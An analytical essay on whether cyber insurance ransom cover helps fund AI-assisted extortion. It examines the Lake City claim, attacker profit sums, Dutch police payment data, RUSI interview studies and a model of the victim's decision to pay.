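# Does insurance for ransom payments pay for AI-assisted extortion?

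## How ransom insurance works and what it is accused of

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data. The word also refers to the crime of demanding money to unlock the data or keep it private. Many organisations carry cyber insurance against attacks on their computer systems, and many of these policies include ransom cover, which reimburses the extortion payment itself. Critics say that ransom cover increases criminals' earnings, and that criminals now use the money to buy AI tools for more attacks. The question is whether ransom cover pays for AI-assisted extortion, meaning extortion in which AI models do a substantial part of the work.

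Dutch police records suggest that insured victims pay larger ransoms, which probably makes extortion more attractive. But the AI tools in recent cases cost so little that few gangs would have needed insurance money to buy them.

### From the attack to the claim

ProPublica's August 2019 investigation *The Extortion Economy* follows one insurance claim almost from start to finish. The victim was a city, but a company would go through much the same steps.

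On June 10, 2019, officials in Lake City, Florida, found they could not make calls or send emails. Attackers had encrypted the city's files with ransomware called Ryuk. The city contacted the Florida League of Cities, which insures more than 550 public bodies and shares its cyber risk with Beazley, an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market.

A firm with its own policy would more likely ring a hotline. A law firm or an outside claims handler usually answers, assesses the attack and recommends companies from a "panel" the insurer has already approved, according to MacColl's *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, a 2023 study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. One of these companies will be an incident response firm, which investigates the attack, restores systems and often negotiates with the attacker. Lawyers lead the process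 partly because lawsuits over leaked personal data were the main worry in the early 2010s, and legal privilege can keep the details of a response confidential.

Beazley asked Lake City for a sample encrypted file and the ransom note so that Coveware, a negotiating firm Beazley had approved, could open talks. The attackers wanted 86 bitcoin, then worth about $700,000, and Coveware negotiated them down to 42. Because bitcoin's price was rising, the 42 bitcoin came to about $460,000, roughly a third less than the original demand in dollars.

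Meanwhile, the city's IT staff and a local contractor were recovering some files from the damaged servers. A city spokesman thought they might eventually have recovered most of the data, but at about three times the cost. The city's policy had a retention, or deductible, of $10,000, which is the part of a loss the policyholder bears, and a limit of $1 million, which is the most the insurer will pay. If the spokesman meant three times the ransom, recovery would have cost around $1.4 million, of which the insurers would have paid $1 million and the city $400,000. Paying the ransom cost the city $10,000 and the insurers about $450,000. This was cheaper for both, and the council approved the payment unanimously on June 24.

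Insurers have tightened their policies since then. MacColl recounts that ransomware claims made cyber insurance unprofitable for many of the largest American insurers in 2020 and 2021. Pain and Noordhoek (2022) report in *Ransomware*, written for the insurers' own Geneva Association, that insurers responded by raising prices and retentions and lowering limits. Insurers also made more use of sub-limits, which are lower caps on one kind of loss within the overall limit. If Lake City's policy had capped ransoms at $250,000 (an invented figure), the city would have had to pay at least $210,000 of the ransom itself, and the council might have questioned the payment.

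Before a ransom is paid, someone also has to check that the recipient is not under sanctions. The US Treasury warned in 2020, and again in September 2021, that a ransom payment can break sanctions law. Liability is strict, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2021), so a payer can face a penalty even without knowing who received the money. Liability can also extend to banks, insurers and any company that helps with the payment, according to *Improved cybersecurity can mitigate sanctions* (2021), a note from the law firm Debevoise. A specialist payment firm usually does the check, using intelligence on the attacker's past behaviour. The result is partly guesswork, because gangs often rename themselves and their members hide their identities. If the insurer suspects that the attacker is a sanctioned group, it cannot reimburse the ransom.

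Lake City sent the money to Coveware, which converted it to bitcoin, paid the attackers and took a fee. The League then reimbursed the city. MacColl says that most ransom cover works this way, with the victim paying first and claiming afterwards, and that many policies require the insurer's written consent before the payment.

The ransom is only part of what insurers pay for after a ransomware attack. Ransoms and negotiators' fees made up 30 percent of the value of ransomware claims in 2020, up from just over 20 percent in 2019, according to figures from the insurer Corvus reproduced by Pain and Noordhoek. Most of the rest was for lost business and recovery work. Some policies don't cover the ransom. Jackson County, Georgia, claimed for a lawyer and credit monitoring after an attack in 2019, but had to pay the ransom of about $400,000 itself.

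### The accusation as a chain

The claim that insurance pays for AI-assisted extortion is really five claims in a row:

1. Ransom cover changes whether victims pay, or how much.
2. That change raises ransom income, the total that criminals receive.
3. Criminals reinvest some of the extra income.
4. Some of the reinvestment buys AI capability.
5. The AI capability produces more extortion.

Ransom income here means the number of attacks, times the payment rate (the share of attacked organisations that pay), times the average payment. Any of the five claims can be true while the next one is false. For example, insured victims could pay twice as much, but the gangs could spend the extra money on cars rather than AI tools. Or the gangs could buy AI tools that they would have bought without the insurance money.

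The whole chain describes a financing effect, in which ransom income lets criminals buy capability they could not otherwise afford. This can only happen if they were short of money before the ransom. A gang that already has a million dollars can pay for an AI subscription without a larger ransom.

Through the incentive effect, higher expected ransoms draw more criminals and more effort into extortion, whether or not anyone was short of money. This requires no reinvestment, since a newcomer who has never received a ransom can respond to news that other criminals' victims pay well. That newcomer may well use AI, but insured ransoms would then have motivated the attack without funding the tool.

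People who make the accusation often treat the financing effect and the incentive effect as one, but they have different remedies. Seizing a gang's savings would weaken the financing effect more than the incentive effect, which depends on how much the next attacker expects to collect.

### The attacker's sum

A simple formula shows where insurance could enter an attacker's thinking:

expected profit per attack = (payment rate × average payment) − cost of the attack

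Take some invented numbers. One victim in five pays, the average payment is $100,000, and an attack costs $5,000. The attacker can expect a profit of $15,000 per attack. Now let ransom cover lift the average payment to $150,000, and the expected profit rises to $25,000. Suppose instead that payments stay where they were and an AI tool makes the attack completely free. The profit only rises to $20,000, because there was only $5,000 of cost to save. (AI can do more than cut costs, of course. A gang that runs three attacks in the time it used to need for one triples its total profit, even if the profit on each attack stays the same.)

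*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (Galinkin, 2021) compares the attacker to someone buying lottery tickets. It gives the expected profit as px − c, where p is the chance that an attack succeeds and the victim pays, x is the payment, and c is the cost. Surveys suggested that 54 percent of attacks managed to encrypt data and that 56 percent of victims then paid, which makes p about 0.30. Galinkin put the cost at $4,200: $3,000 for the ransomware, $400 for access to machines, and $800 for a loader, the small program that installs the rest. An attacker therefore breaks even at a ransom of about $13,900. Two estimates of the average payment at the time were $170,404 and $312,493, or 12 and 22 times the break-even ransom.

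With these inputs, an attack yields between $47,000 and $90,000 on average. (Galinkin gives the upper figure as about $171,000, which is correct only if every attack succeeds.) Attacks would stop being profitable only if the share of victims who pay after a successful attack fell from 56 percent to between 2.5 and 4.6 percent.

The dollar amounts are uncertain. The 56 percent comes from a Kaspersky survey of consumers, but the payments were made by organisations. The $4,200 leaves out wages and money laundering. It also leaves out the split of the ransom under ransomware-as-a-service, in which a group supplies the software and partners, called affiliates, carry out the attacks for a share. But the average payment is at least 12 times the break-even ransom, so attacks would still be profitable even if the inputs were wrong by a lot.

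Galinkin argues that insurance does nothing to remove the attacker's incentive, because the attacker still gets the money. That would make insurance useless against ransomware. Critics go further and think it makes ransomware worse, which can be true only if ransom cover raises either p or x.

### The charge and the insurers' answers

ProPublica reported in 2019 that insurers approve ransoms because a ransom is often cheaper than weeks of lost revenue. "Cyber insurance is what's keeping ransomware alive today," said Fabian Wosar of the antivirus company Emsisoft, one of its sources. Wosar also recalled that a small insurer had named some of its customers on its website, and that attackers then hit three of them. Most of ProPublica's evidence was anecdotes from people who worked on claims, but it also reported that the average ransom among Coveware's clients had risen sixfold in less than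 a year, to about $36,000. Insurance is only one possible explanation for that rise. MacColl attributes the growth in payments to gangs targeting larger businesses.

In January 2021 Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, accused insurers of inadvertently funding organised crime. "People are paying bitcoin to criminals and claiming back cash," he told the Guardian, Insurance Times reported. According to the news site DIGIT, Martin wanted the government to seriously consider banning insured ransom payments, or at least hold a major consultation with the industry.

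The fullest early statement of the accusation came that June in another RUSI paper. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) said that ransom payments attract more criminals to ransomware (the incentive effect) and enable existing gangs to "invest in and expand their capabilities" (the financing effect). The present accusation is that those capabilities now include AI tools. The security writer Schneier (2021), in *Insurance and Ransomware*, quoted the passage and added that insurance steers companies to the cheapest fix, which is often paying the ransom.

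MacColl and colleagues had some evidence that criminals care about insurance. A member of the LockBit gang had told interviewers that payment was "all but guaranteed" if the victim had a policy, and one security firm had seen an attacker steal a victim's policy and set the demand near its limit. But MacColl and colleagues found no clear evidence that insurers actively encourage customers to pay, and they pointed out that many businesses facing weeks of downtime would pay with or without insurance.

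By then, insurers and brokers had begun to respond. *Cyber Insurance is Supporting the Fight Against Ransomware* (October 2019), by the broker Marsh, argues that attackers rarely choose their victims and simply hit whoever is vulnerable, and that ransoms usually top out at five figures, too little for insurance to be much of an incentive. It adds that the customer always decides whether to pay, and that a company without insurance has even more reason to pay, since nobody will cover its losses if it refuses. In 2021, the Association of British Insurers replied to Martin that firms could face financial ruin without cover and that insurance was no substitute for prevention, according to FStech's *UK insurers defend ransomware payment coverage*.

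The point about small ransoms is out of date, since Coveware's average ransom had passed $220,000 by early 2021. The point about targeting may be true of most attacks, but an attacker who breaks in at random can still read the victim's insurance policy before setting the ransom.

People still disagree about who made the decision in Lake City. The city's spokesman said the insurance company made it for them. Someone directly involved told MacColl that this was wrong, since the insurer attended none of the decision-making meetings and the guidance came from an outside lawyer. It may not matter much who is right, because insurance can change a decision without anyone giving advice. It changes what each option costs the victim, and by the rough sums above, Lake City was choosing between a cost of $10,000 and one of $400,000.

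Pain and Noordhoek concede more than Marsh did, accepting that every ransom raises the risk for everyone else and that insurance could in theory make this worse. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or pay more, when someone else bears the cost. They discuss a "third-party" version, in which outsiders, here the criminals, behave worse because there is an insurer to extract money from. Pain and Noordhoek still conclude that insurance does more to solve the problem than to cause it, because policies come with expert help and security requirements.

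Marsh's last point is the hardest for the critics to answer. Cyber insurance usually covers downtime and recovery as well as ransoms, so it also makes refusing cheaper. Atlanta had a cyber policy, turned down a demand for $51,000 and spent about $8.5 million on the response and recovery. But Baltimore had no cyber insurance and also refused to pay, spending more than $5.3 million by August 2019 over a ransom of $76,000. Ransom cover encourages victims to pay, while the rest of the policy makes it easier to refuse until the limit is reached. Working out which effect is stronger requires records of what insured and uninsured victims actually paid, not just policy wordings.

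## Dutch police records: what insured victims paid

*Ransomware Economics* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) compared insured and uninsured victims. It combined 525 ransomware cases that victims reported to the Dutch police from 2019 to 2022 with 116 from an incident response firm, since victims who pay may prefer not to tell the police. Removing failed attacks, attacks on private individuals and duplicates left 481 attacks on organisations, and the paper describes the payments in 430 of these.

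The team noted whether each victim had insurance that covered ransomware attacks. Some such policies, like Jackson County's, don't cover the ransom itself. The study also has no variable for what the insurer paid. Its results therefore cover insured victims in general, including some who may have paid the ransom themselves.

### The raw figures

The team knew the insurance status of 382 victims:

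| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 75 | 307 |
| Victims who paid | 33 (44%) | 75 (24%) |
| Total paid | €23.4 million | €10.0 million |
| Average payment | €708,105 | €133,016 |
| Income per attack, counting refusals as zero | €311,600 | €32,500 |

Insured victims suffered a fifth of these attacks and paid 70 percent of the money. On average, an attack on an insured victim brought in 9.6 times as much as an attack on an uninsured one. Insured victims were 1.8 times as likely to pay and their average payment was 5.3 times as large, so payment size explains most of the gap.

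None of this shows that insurance made anyone pay. Large companies may be more likely to buy cyber insurance, and they can also afford larger ransoms. A fair comparison would be between insured and uninsured victims who are otherwise alike.

### Whether to pay, and how much

Most victims (72 percent) paid nothing, and a single average over everybody would mix up refusals with small payments. Meurs and colleagues therefore used a hurdle model, which splits the outcome in two:

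expected ransom = chance of paying × average ransom among those who pay

This is the same product as in the attacker's calculation. The team estimated the chance of paying from 382 attacks, and the size of the ransom only from the victims who paid. Both estimates control for the year, the victim's revenue, the state of its backups, whether the attackers stole data, and whether the case came from the police, the incident response firm or both.

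Insurance had no detectable effect on whether victims paid. Its coefficient was −0.23 with a p-value of 0.61, so a gap at least that large would appear about 61 percent of the time if insurance made no difference.

Insured victims who paid, however, paid about 2.8 times as much as comparable uninsured payers. The coefficient was 1.03 on a logarithmic scale, with a p-value below 0.001, and e^1.03 is about 2.8. The paper also prints 2.7 in places. The standard error of 0.29 gives a 95 percent range of 1.6 to 4.9 times.

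Insured victims paid nearly twice as often as uninsured victims, 44 percent compared with 24 percent, but the difference disappears after controls. Similarly, 40 percent of victims paid if the attackers had stolen data and 25 percent if they had not, and that difference also disappears after controls. The Record's *Who pays, and why* reported the insurance result correctly but got the data theft result wrong. The Record then published a correction saying that data theft is associated with larger payments, not with a higher likelihood of paying.

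Still, the payment result is imprecise. Given the standard error, insurance could have cut the odds of paying by two thirds or almost doubled them. Controlling for whether a victim used the incident response firm may also hide part of the effect. Just over half of the firm's clients paid, against 21 percent of victims who appear only in the police files. If insurers send victims to such a firm, and the firm makes payment more likely, the control removes that part of insurance's effect. But victims in the worst trouble are probably the most likely to call for help, and many of them would have paid anyway.

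### What the larger payments are worth to criminals

If insurance caused the whole 2.8 multiple, then without it the insured victims would have paid about €8.4 million (23.4 ÷ 2.8) instead of €23.4 million. The total paid by victims of known insurance status would have fallen from €33.3 million to €18.3 million, a cut of €15 million, or 45 percent.

The 95 percent range for the cut is €8.6 million (26 percent) to €18.6 million (56 percent). All these sums hold only if the same victims would still have paid and the gangs would still have carried out the same attacks.

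Even the low figure would matter for ransom income. But the statistical range covers only chance variation, not the possibility that insured victims would have paid more even without insurance.

### Is insurance the cause?

There are two good reasons to think selection effects account for part of the 2.8. One is that companies that depend heavily on their computers have more reason to buy cyber insurance and also lose more with each day of downtime. The study doesn't control for the cost of downtime, which can differ greatly between two firms with the same revenue and the same backups. A wholesaler that takes every order online would probably pay more to get its systems back than a builder whose crews can carry on working.

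The other is that insured victims may have been attacked by gangs that demand more. In an earlier paper on the police files, also called *Ransomware*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2022) broke down 353 attacks by type of ransomware. Among Conti's victims, 28.6 percent had insurance and the average demand was about €6.6 million, compared with 3.2 percent and about €21,000 among Phobos's victims. Conti's victims were also much bigger, with a median revenue of €31 million compared with €1 million. If Conti demands a lot from everybody, its insured victims will raise the average for insured victims even if Conti doesn't consider insurance when setting demands.

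The 2023 model controls for revenue and data theft, which should catch some of this, but it doesn't control for the gang. The 2022 analysis did include the type of ransomware, and insurance still predicted the opening demand, so the choice of gang is less likely to explain everything. However, this isn't independent evidence, because the two analyses share most of their cases. The opening demand was also missing for more than half of the cases, and the team filled the gaps with statistical estimates.

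The average of €708,105 for insured victims also comes from only 33 payers, and ransoms are extremely uneven. Across all payers, the average was €431,002 but the median was €35,000. A single large payment can therefore change the average substantially. If one insured victim had paid €10 million, for example, the other 32 would have averaged about €418,000.

Missing insurance records could matter even more. Victims whose insurance status was unknown paid €17.1 million of the €50.4 million total, and the paper's averages imply that there were only nine such victims. The raw gap in average payments would shrink from 5.3 times to 2.2 times if all nine were uninsured, and grow to 7.2 times if all nine were insured. The published totals aren't enough to calculate how far the 2.8 figure would move, but it could change a good deal.

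The police records miss many attacks. In *Double-Extortion Ransomware*, a magazine version of his doctoral thesis, Meurs (2025) estimates that police reports, incident response firms and the gangs' own leak sites together capture only about 40 percent of attacks on medium-sized and large Dutch companies. The measured gap between what insured and uninsured victims paid is too small if insured victims who pay large ransoms tend not to report them, and too large if uninsured victims are the ones who stay quiet.

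The thesis doesn't settle the matter, since its payment analysis uses the same 382 attacks. Its wording is more confident than the 2023 paper's, though. The magazine version says that insured companies pay 2.7 times as much because criminals know the insurance will cover it, and a University of Twente summary says that insurance "increases" the ransom by a factor of 2.8. The 2023 paper suggested moral hazard as a possible reason for the larger payments, but noted that it should also make more victims willing to pay, which the team did not find.

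Newer Dutch records may eventually help provide a better test. The police, prosecutors, security firms and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) shared information on incidents every month during 2025, according to the NCSC's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2025*. A better test would need many more than 33 insured payers, with the insurance status, payment, gang and cost of downtime recorded for each case.

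My own reading of these objections has to stay a rough one, but selection probably pushes the multiple up more than down.

 If the true multiple were 1.5, for example, removing it would cut the €33.3 million by €7.8 million, or 23 percent.

### Insurance in the negotiation

Two years later, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same 481 attacks in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, splitting each into six stages. The attacker decides whether to negotiate, the victim decides whether to reply, the attacker may offer a discount, the two sides agree on its size, the victim pays or refuses, and the attacker either keeps the agreement or demands more. The last stage had too few cases for a statistical test.

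Insurance made no detectable difference to whether victims replied (p = 0.47), whether they got a discount (p = 0.89) or whether they paid (p = 0.83). The only effect the team found was that insured victims got discounts about 22 percent smaller, in euros, than uninsured victims facing the same opening demand.

If an uninsured victim bargains a €1 million opening demand down to €600,000, the discount is €400,000. An insured victim facing the same demand would get about €310,000 off and pay €690,000, only 15 percent more. Smaller discounts could produce the whole 2.8 multiple only if uninsured victims got nearly 90 percent off. So if insurance does cause most of the multiple, it must do so mainly by raising the opening demand, which the 2025 analysis was not designed to explain.

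The discount result is also fairly fragile. Its p-value was 0.039, and the team tested insurance at four stages. If insurance had no effect anywhere, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about 15 percent of the time.

The 2025 paper supports the suspicion that insurance affects payment partly through incident response firms. Victims who used such a firm were far more likely to reply to the attacker and to get a discount, and victims who replied were far more likely to pay. After accounting for replies and discounts, the team found that the firm itself had no detectable effect on payment. Insurance could therefore lead to more payments by bringing in a negotiator, even though its direct effect is close to zero. How often that happens can't be determined from the study, because there is no way to tell which victims would have hired a negotiator without a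 policy.

Meurs and colleagues also think that cover for lost business keeps insured victims from paying more often than uninsured ones, much as Marsh argued. For example, an uninsured company that would lose €800,000 by refusing to pay saves money by paying any ransom below that amount. If it has a policy that covers both the ransom and the lost business, with a retention of €50,000 and a high limit, paying and refusing both cost it €50,000, so it has no financial reason to prefer either. But a ransom of €1 million, which would have cost it more than refusing if it were uninsured, now costs it no more than a ransom of €500,000. (The insurer would still object, since refusing is €200,000 cheaper.) That would fit the Dutch pattern, in which insured victims paid about as often as uninsured ones but paid larger amounts.

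### When attackers find the policy

An attacker who reads a victim's insurance policy before setting the ransom is practising price discrimination, charging each buyer according to what that buyer will pay. The insurance magazine Leader's Edge (2022) claimed that hackers look for the cyber policy first and that the companies with the highest limits face the largest demands, but it gave no data. The 2025 paper cites a report that Conti prioritised stealing financial and insurance documents. According to a summary by the cybersecurity research site SoS-VO, MacColl's British interviews also revealed cases of attackers using stolen policies to raise their demands.

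So the practice exists, but how common it is and how much it adds to the average ransom are much less clear. The 2.8 in Meurs's thesis compares ransoms that victims paid, not ransoms that attackers demanded, and the model has no variable for whether the attacker had seen the policy. Press coverage made it sound as though Meurs had measured the effect of attackers finding the policy. The Register's *Guess what happens when ransomware fiends find 'insurance' 'policy' in your files* (2025) said that attackers multiply their demands by 2.8 when they detect insurance, and TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance* said much the same.

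The 2022 finding on opening demands is closer to what the headlines describe. Insured victims faced higher demands, after controls for revenue, sector and data theft. But an attacker might have asked for more because the victim looked dependent on its systems, without ever reading its insurance policy.

Researchers could use the existing files to test whether stolen policies drive the larger ransoms. If they do, insurance should make more difference to payments when the attackers took data than when they didn't. Meurs and colleagues estimated the effects of insurance and data theft separately and did not report whether one strengthens the other. Data theft alone was associated with payments 4.4 times as large, and some of that difference could come from attackers reading the victim's policy or accounts. (The abstract says 5.5 times, but the coefficient of 1.49 gives 4.4.) The test would be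 imperfect because an attacker can read a policy on the victim's server without copying it.

In the magazine version of the thesis, Meurs quotes an affiliate of the LockBit gang whose account gives some support to Marsh's claim that attackers rarely choose their victims. The affiliate said that higher revenue was better, but that the group had no particular reason to pick one company over another and no time to prepare for a specific target. An attacker like that hits an insured victim in only about one attack in five, going by the Dutch files, so whether the next attack is worth attempting depends on the average payment across all victims.

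In the Dutch files, that average was about €87,300 per successful attack. Removing the entire 2.8 multiple would have reduced it to about €48,000. Galinkin's cost estimate of $4,200 per attack comes to roughly $7,800 per successful attack if 54 percent of attacks encrypt data. An attacker would therefore have lost almost half the expected income and still collected about six times the cost. Even the uninsured victims paid an average of €32,500 per attack, about four times the cost.

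## The British interview study and a model of the decision to pay

The Dutch files record what victims paid, but little about how they decided. For MacColl's 2023 RUSI study, researchers from RUSI and three British universities asked 65 people who sell the policies or handle the attacks how victims make that decision. They held the interviews between September 2021 and February 2022, then discussed the emerging themes with 49 participants in an online workshop. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security agency, funded the work.

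Thirty of the 65 interviewees worked in insurance, including ten underwriters (who decide which customers to accept and at what price) and five brokers. Another 18 worked in cyber security, half of them in incident response. Seven came from organisations that buy insurance, and the other ten came from government, law firms, law enforcement and academia. The team didn't recruit insured or uninsured victims as a group.

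### "No compelling evidence"

The study's main finding is that there is "no compelling evidence" that insured victims are much more likely to pay than uninsured ones. Almost all interviewees agreed that insurers don't tell victims whether to pay. A director at an incident response firm had never seen an insurer do so in "many hundreds of situations", and MacColl heard the same from practitioners who blamed insurance for the growth of ransomware.

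The interviews are good evidence about who says what during an attack, because many of the interviewees take part in the response. They are much weaker evidence about how insurance affects the decision to pay, because no interviewee could observe what the same victim would have done without a policy. That includes the police officers and policymakers who said that insurance fuels payments. An incident responder who gets most of their work through insurers' panels probably sees few uninsured victims to compare with insured ones.

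Some interviewees also had a reason to defend the industry. *Cyber Insurance and Ransomware*, a set of slides on the project by Nurse, Mott and colleagues (2023), quotes one who thought that nobody in the industry wanted to admit on the record that insurance had amplified ransomware. The interviews were anonymous, which makes candour easier, but nearly half of the interviewees worked in the industry, and one of the study's peer reviewers came from the Association of British Insurers. Admissions that hurt the industry's case therefore deserve extra weight, such as one broker's remark to MacColl that when a client refuses to pay, "quite often it can cost us a lot more money".

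The interviews also took place after insurers had begun to tighten their terms. A director at a ransomware recovery firm told the workshop that a few years earlier companies were definitely paying when it wasn't a last resort, and called this "ridiculous and outrageous behaviour". MacColl accepts that insurance may have led to more payments in those years.

RUSI's *No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom* (2023) quotes a bolder conclusion, that cyber insurance "is not fueling the ransomware epidemic" by encouraging victims to pay. The interviews can't support that. Failing to find an effect is good evidence against it only if the method would probably have found it, and 65 interviews without a comparison group could easily miss a payment rate that was, say, ten percentage points higher among insured victims.

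The Dutch estimate was too imprecise to settle that question. The claim also covers only the likelihood of payment, and Meurs and colleagues did find a difference in the size of payments. MacColl concedes that stolen policies may inflate ransoms, especially at small firms, whose policy limits tend to be much higher than their cash reserves. The security company NCC Group studied more than 700 negotiations and found that a stolen policy severely limits the victim's options.

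The team had evidence besides interviews on whether attackers seek out insured companies. Criminals who break into networks often sell the access to ransomware gangs, and their advertisements typically list the victim's country, industry, revenue and number of devices. MacColl found an advertisement that mentioned cyber insurance, but this didn't appear to be common. That fits the account of the LockBit affiliate whom Meurs quoted.

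### Payment as a last resort

MacColl's team was more critical of insurers on ransom discipline, the shared practice among insurers and negotiators that keeps ransoms rare and small and delays their payment. The idea comes from kidnap insurance. The team found no strong evidence that cyber insurers or the response firms on their panels were creating such discipline across the market.

Insurers often said that they approve ransoms only as a "last resort", but a claims manager at an American insurer admitted that policies tend not to specify what a victim must try first. An American broker had yet to see an insurer overrule a client who had decided to pay. Payments that might break sanctions are the exception. At least one response firm reportedly took a percentage of every ransom it helped to pay, which would weaken its incentive to negotiate a lower one.

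There were also signs of improvement, as some claims handlers withheld approval until the negotiators had brought the ransom down. LockBit even warned victims in its ransom note about "sneaky" insurers who disrupt negotiations by never paying the maximum in the contract.

MacColl doesn't call for a ban on ransom payments or on ransom cover. The nine recommendations are mainly about making the last resort mean something and about getting more payments reported:

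- Insurers should agree on minimum conditions for ransom cover, including a sanctions check, notice to law enforcement and written evidence that the victim has exhausted its other options.
- Policies should require victims to notify the National Cyber Security Centre and Action Fraud, the national fraud reporting centre, before paying. Regulators should impose this if insurers don't.
- Insurers should demand written evidence of how negotiations went, and choose response firms with a proven record of avoiding payment.
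- The government should study the response firms, explore licences for companies that send cryptocurrency on victims' behalf, and make its money-laundering reports suitable for ransoms.

The other two recommendations are for closer work between the National Cyber Security Centre and insurers, through shared attack warnings and staff secondments.

### What pushes a victim either way

The same seven researchers used the 65 interviews again in a more theoretical paper, *How Cyber-Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023). It reports that the interviewees were divided on whether insured victims are more likely to pay. One interviewee, quoted in Nurse and colleagues' slides, said that insurance gives victims other options and "actually makes it less likely that they'd pay."

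To make sense of the disagreement, Cartwright and colleagues proposed a game-theoretic framework, meaning one in which each party chooses its best move given what the others are likely to do. It separates the channels through which insurance can encourage or discourage payment. (Edward Cartwright also worked on the Dutch studies, so the two lines of research aren't fully separate.)

A stripped-down version of the victim's decision fits on one line. The victim pays if

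ransom − refund for the ransom < recovery cost − refund for the recovery

where the recovery cost includes lost business, and the refunds come from the insurer. Without insurance both refunds are zero, and the victim simply picks the smaller bill.

Ransom cover shrinks the left side, so it encourages payment. It may also help victims who would like to pay but don't have the money. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Victim decision making during ransomware attacks* (2026) lists whether the victim can afford the ransom among the factors in the decision. The victim usually has to find the cash before the insurer refunds it, which limits how much insurance helps. But a bank or a parent company would probably lend more readily if the insurer had already agreed to the refund.

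An insurer can also have a financial reason to favour payment. If it covers lost business, a quick ransom may cost it less than a longer interruption, as the broker admitted. Even if the insurer gives no advice, this could affect the victim through the lawyers and negotiators on its panel. MacColl doesn't rule out that they reflect the preferences of the insurer that chose them. But some underwriters said that demands on medium-sized firms had grown so large that several weeks of downtime would cost less than paying.

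Cover for recovery and lost business reduces the right side, so it encourages victims to refuse to pay. It also gives them more time to decide, and a director at a recovery firm that had managed hundreds of negotiations told the RUSI workshop that delaying the decision by even a few days makes payment less likely.

Expert help can lower the recovery cost. A response firm may know of a free decryption key, find a way to repair the backups, or recognise a gang whose keys don't work. MacColl thinks this matters mostly for smaller organisations, because the large companies in the sample already had such firms on retainer. However, the Dutch results suggest that bringing in a negotiator may also lead to more payments.

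Insurers can also lower the recovery cost before any attack by refusing to cover firms with poor security. By late 2021 nearly all organisations needed off-site backups and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) to get ransomware cover, with exceptions for some of the smallest. One underwriter told MacColl that ten key measures stop 80 to 90 percent of ransomware, though this is an insurer's estimate. A firm that can restore its own files also has less reason to pay for a decryption key.

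### One firm, four policies

A hypothetical firm faces a ransom of £500,000. If it refuses to pay, recovery and lost business will cost £400,000. For simplicity, the example assumes that if it pays, everything works again at no further cost. Any policy it has carries a retention of £50,000 and a high limit.

| Cover | If the firm pays | If the firm refuses | Who decides | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
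| None | Firm £500,000 | Firm £400,000 | Firm | Refuse |
| Ransom only | Firm £50,000, insurer £450,000 | Firm £400,000, insurer £0 | Firm, with the insurer's consent | Pay |
| Recovery only | Firm £500,000, insurer £0 | Firm £50,000, insurer £350,000 | Firm | Refuse |
| Both | Firm £50,000, insurer £450,000 | Firm £50,000, insurer £350,000 | Insurer, if it uses its right to withhold consent | Refuse if the insurer insists, otherwise open |

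Ransom cover on its own leads the firm to pay when it would otherwise have refused. Paying saves the firm £350,000 but costs the firm and the insurer together £100,000 more than refusing would. The insurer could withhold its consent, but the American broker's experience suggests it probably wouldn't.

If a policy covers only recovery costs, the insurer would be better off if the firm paid the ransom itself. The insurer can't do much about this, because the firm doesn't need its consent to refuse to pay.

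The last row is closest to a typical policy. In 2020 the OECD found that all 35 standalone cyber insurance products it looked at offered some cover for extortion. MacColl's proposed minimum conditions would make the biggest difference in this row, because the firm loses £50,000 either way. The firm would have to show that it had tried to recover before the insurer refunded anything.

A sub-limit of £250,000 on ransoms would work too, since paying would then cost the firm £250,000 and refusing still only £50,000.

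If the backups turn out to be useless and refusing would cost £900,000, the uninsured firm would want to pay. Ransom cover wouldn't change that choice, but a firm with only recovery cover would now refuse. A firm with both would still be indifferent, but its insurer would now prefer paying the ransom, because that would cost the insurer £450,000 and recovery would cost it £850,000.

Two interviewees can therefore disagree even if both are honest. One may remember a firm that had good backups but paid because its insurer refunded the ransom, while the other remembers a firm that lost its backups but didn't pay because its insurer was covering its lost sales. Cartwright and colleagues likewise reconcile the opposing views by pointing to the circumstances, including how much business the victim loses, how hard its systems are to restore, and whether the attackers have taken sensitive data.

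A summary of the paper in The Geneva Association's *The Geneva Papers* (2023) reports more specifically that the insured were more likely to pay in highly severe attacks. In the example, this happens if the firm is short of cash. With only £200,000 in the bank and no policy, it can't pay £500,000, even though paying would save it £400,000. With both kinds of cover, it has a refund to borrow against and an insurer that would like it to pay. This result is better read as a prediction that still needs to be tested against payment records, because the paper's abstract credits the reconciliation to the model. The summary makes it sound like a count of real attacks.

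The decision is harder when data has been stolen, because the victim may fear embarrassment, lawsuits or harm to its customers, which backups can't prevent. In the example with working backups, the uninsured firm would pay only if keeping the data private were worth more than £100,000 to it. The firm with both kinds of cover would pay for even the slightest advantage, because its own bill is the same either way. So full cover could raise the payment rate most in data-theft extortion, where criminals demand money not to publish what they stole.

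Whether it does so in practice is unclear. Some negotiators told MacColl that they advise against paying to keep stolen data from being published, because the victim has to notify regulators anyway and can't check that the criminals have deleted anything. Lawyers, who often lead the response for insured victims, may give the opposite advice if they are worried about lawsuits. Some companies pay as a precaution. The meat processor JBS paid $11 million in 2021 while maintaining that no data had been compromised.

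### Who has cover, and how well protected they are

Cartwright and colleagues also used the UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, which asks businesses and charities about their defences. According to The Geneva Association, their analysis showed that businesses with cyber insurance have significantly better security, which suggests they are less exposed to the severe attacks in which the model predicts more payments. If so, insurance could make severe attacks rarer but make victims more likely to pay when they happen.

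The survey result could be a selection effect, since careful firms may be the ones that buy insurance. The demands insurers make before selling a policy could also produce it. Comparing insured and uninsured firms at one point in time can't separate these two explanations.

By contrast, the security company Sophos surveyed 5,600 professionals at mid-sized organisations in 31 countries for a 2022 report and found that 89 percent of recent ransomware victims had cyber insurance, compared with 70 percent of the rest. In *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023) discuss three possible reasons for the difference. Victims may have bought insurance after the attack, attackers may prefer insured targets, or firms that know they are vulnerable may be more eager to buy it. If the first explanation is right, the figures are not evidence of the effects of insurance.

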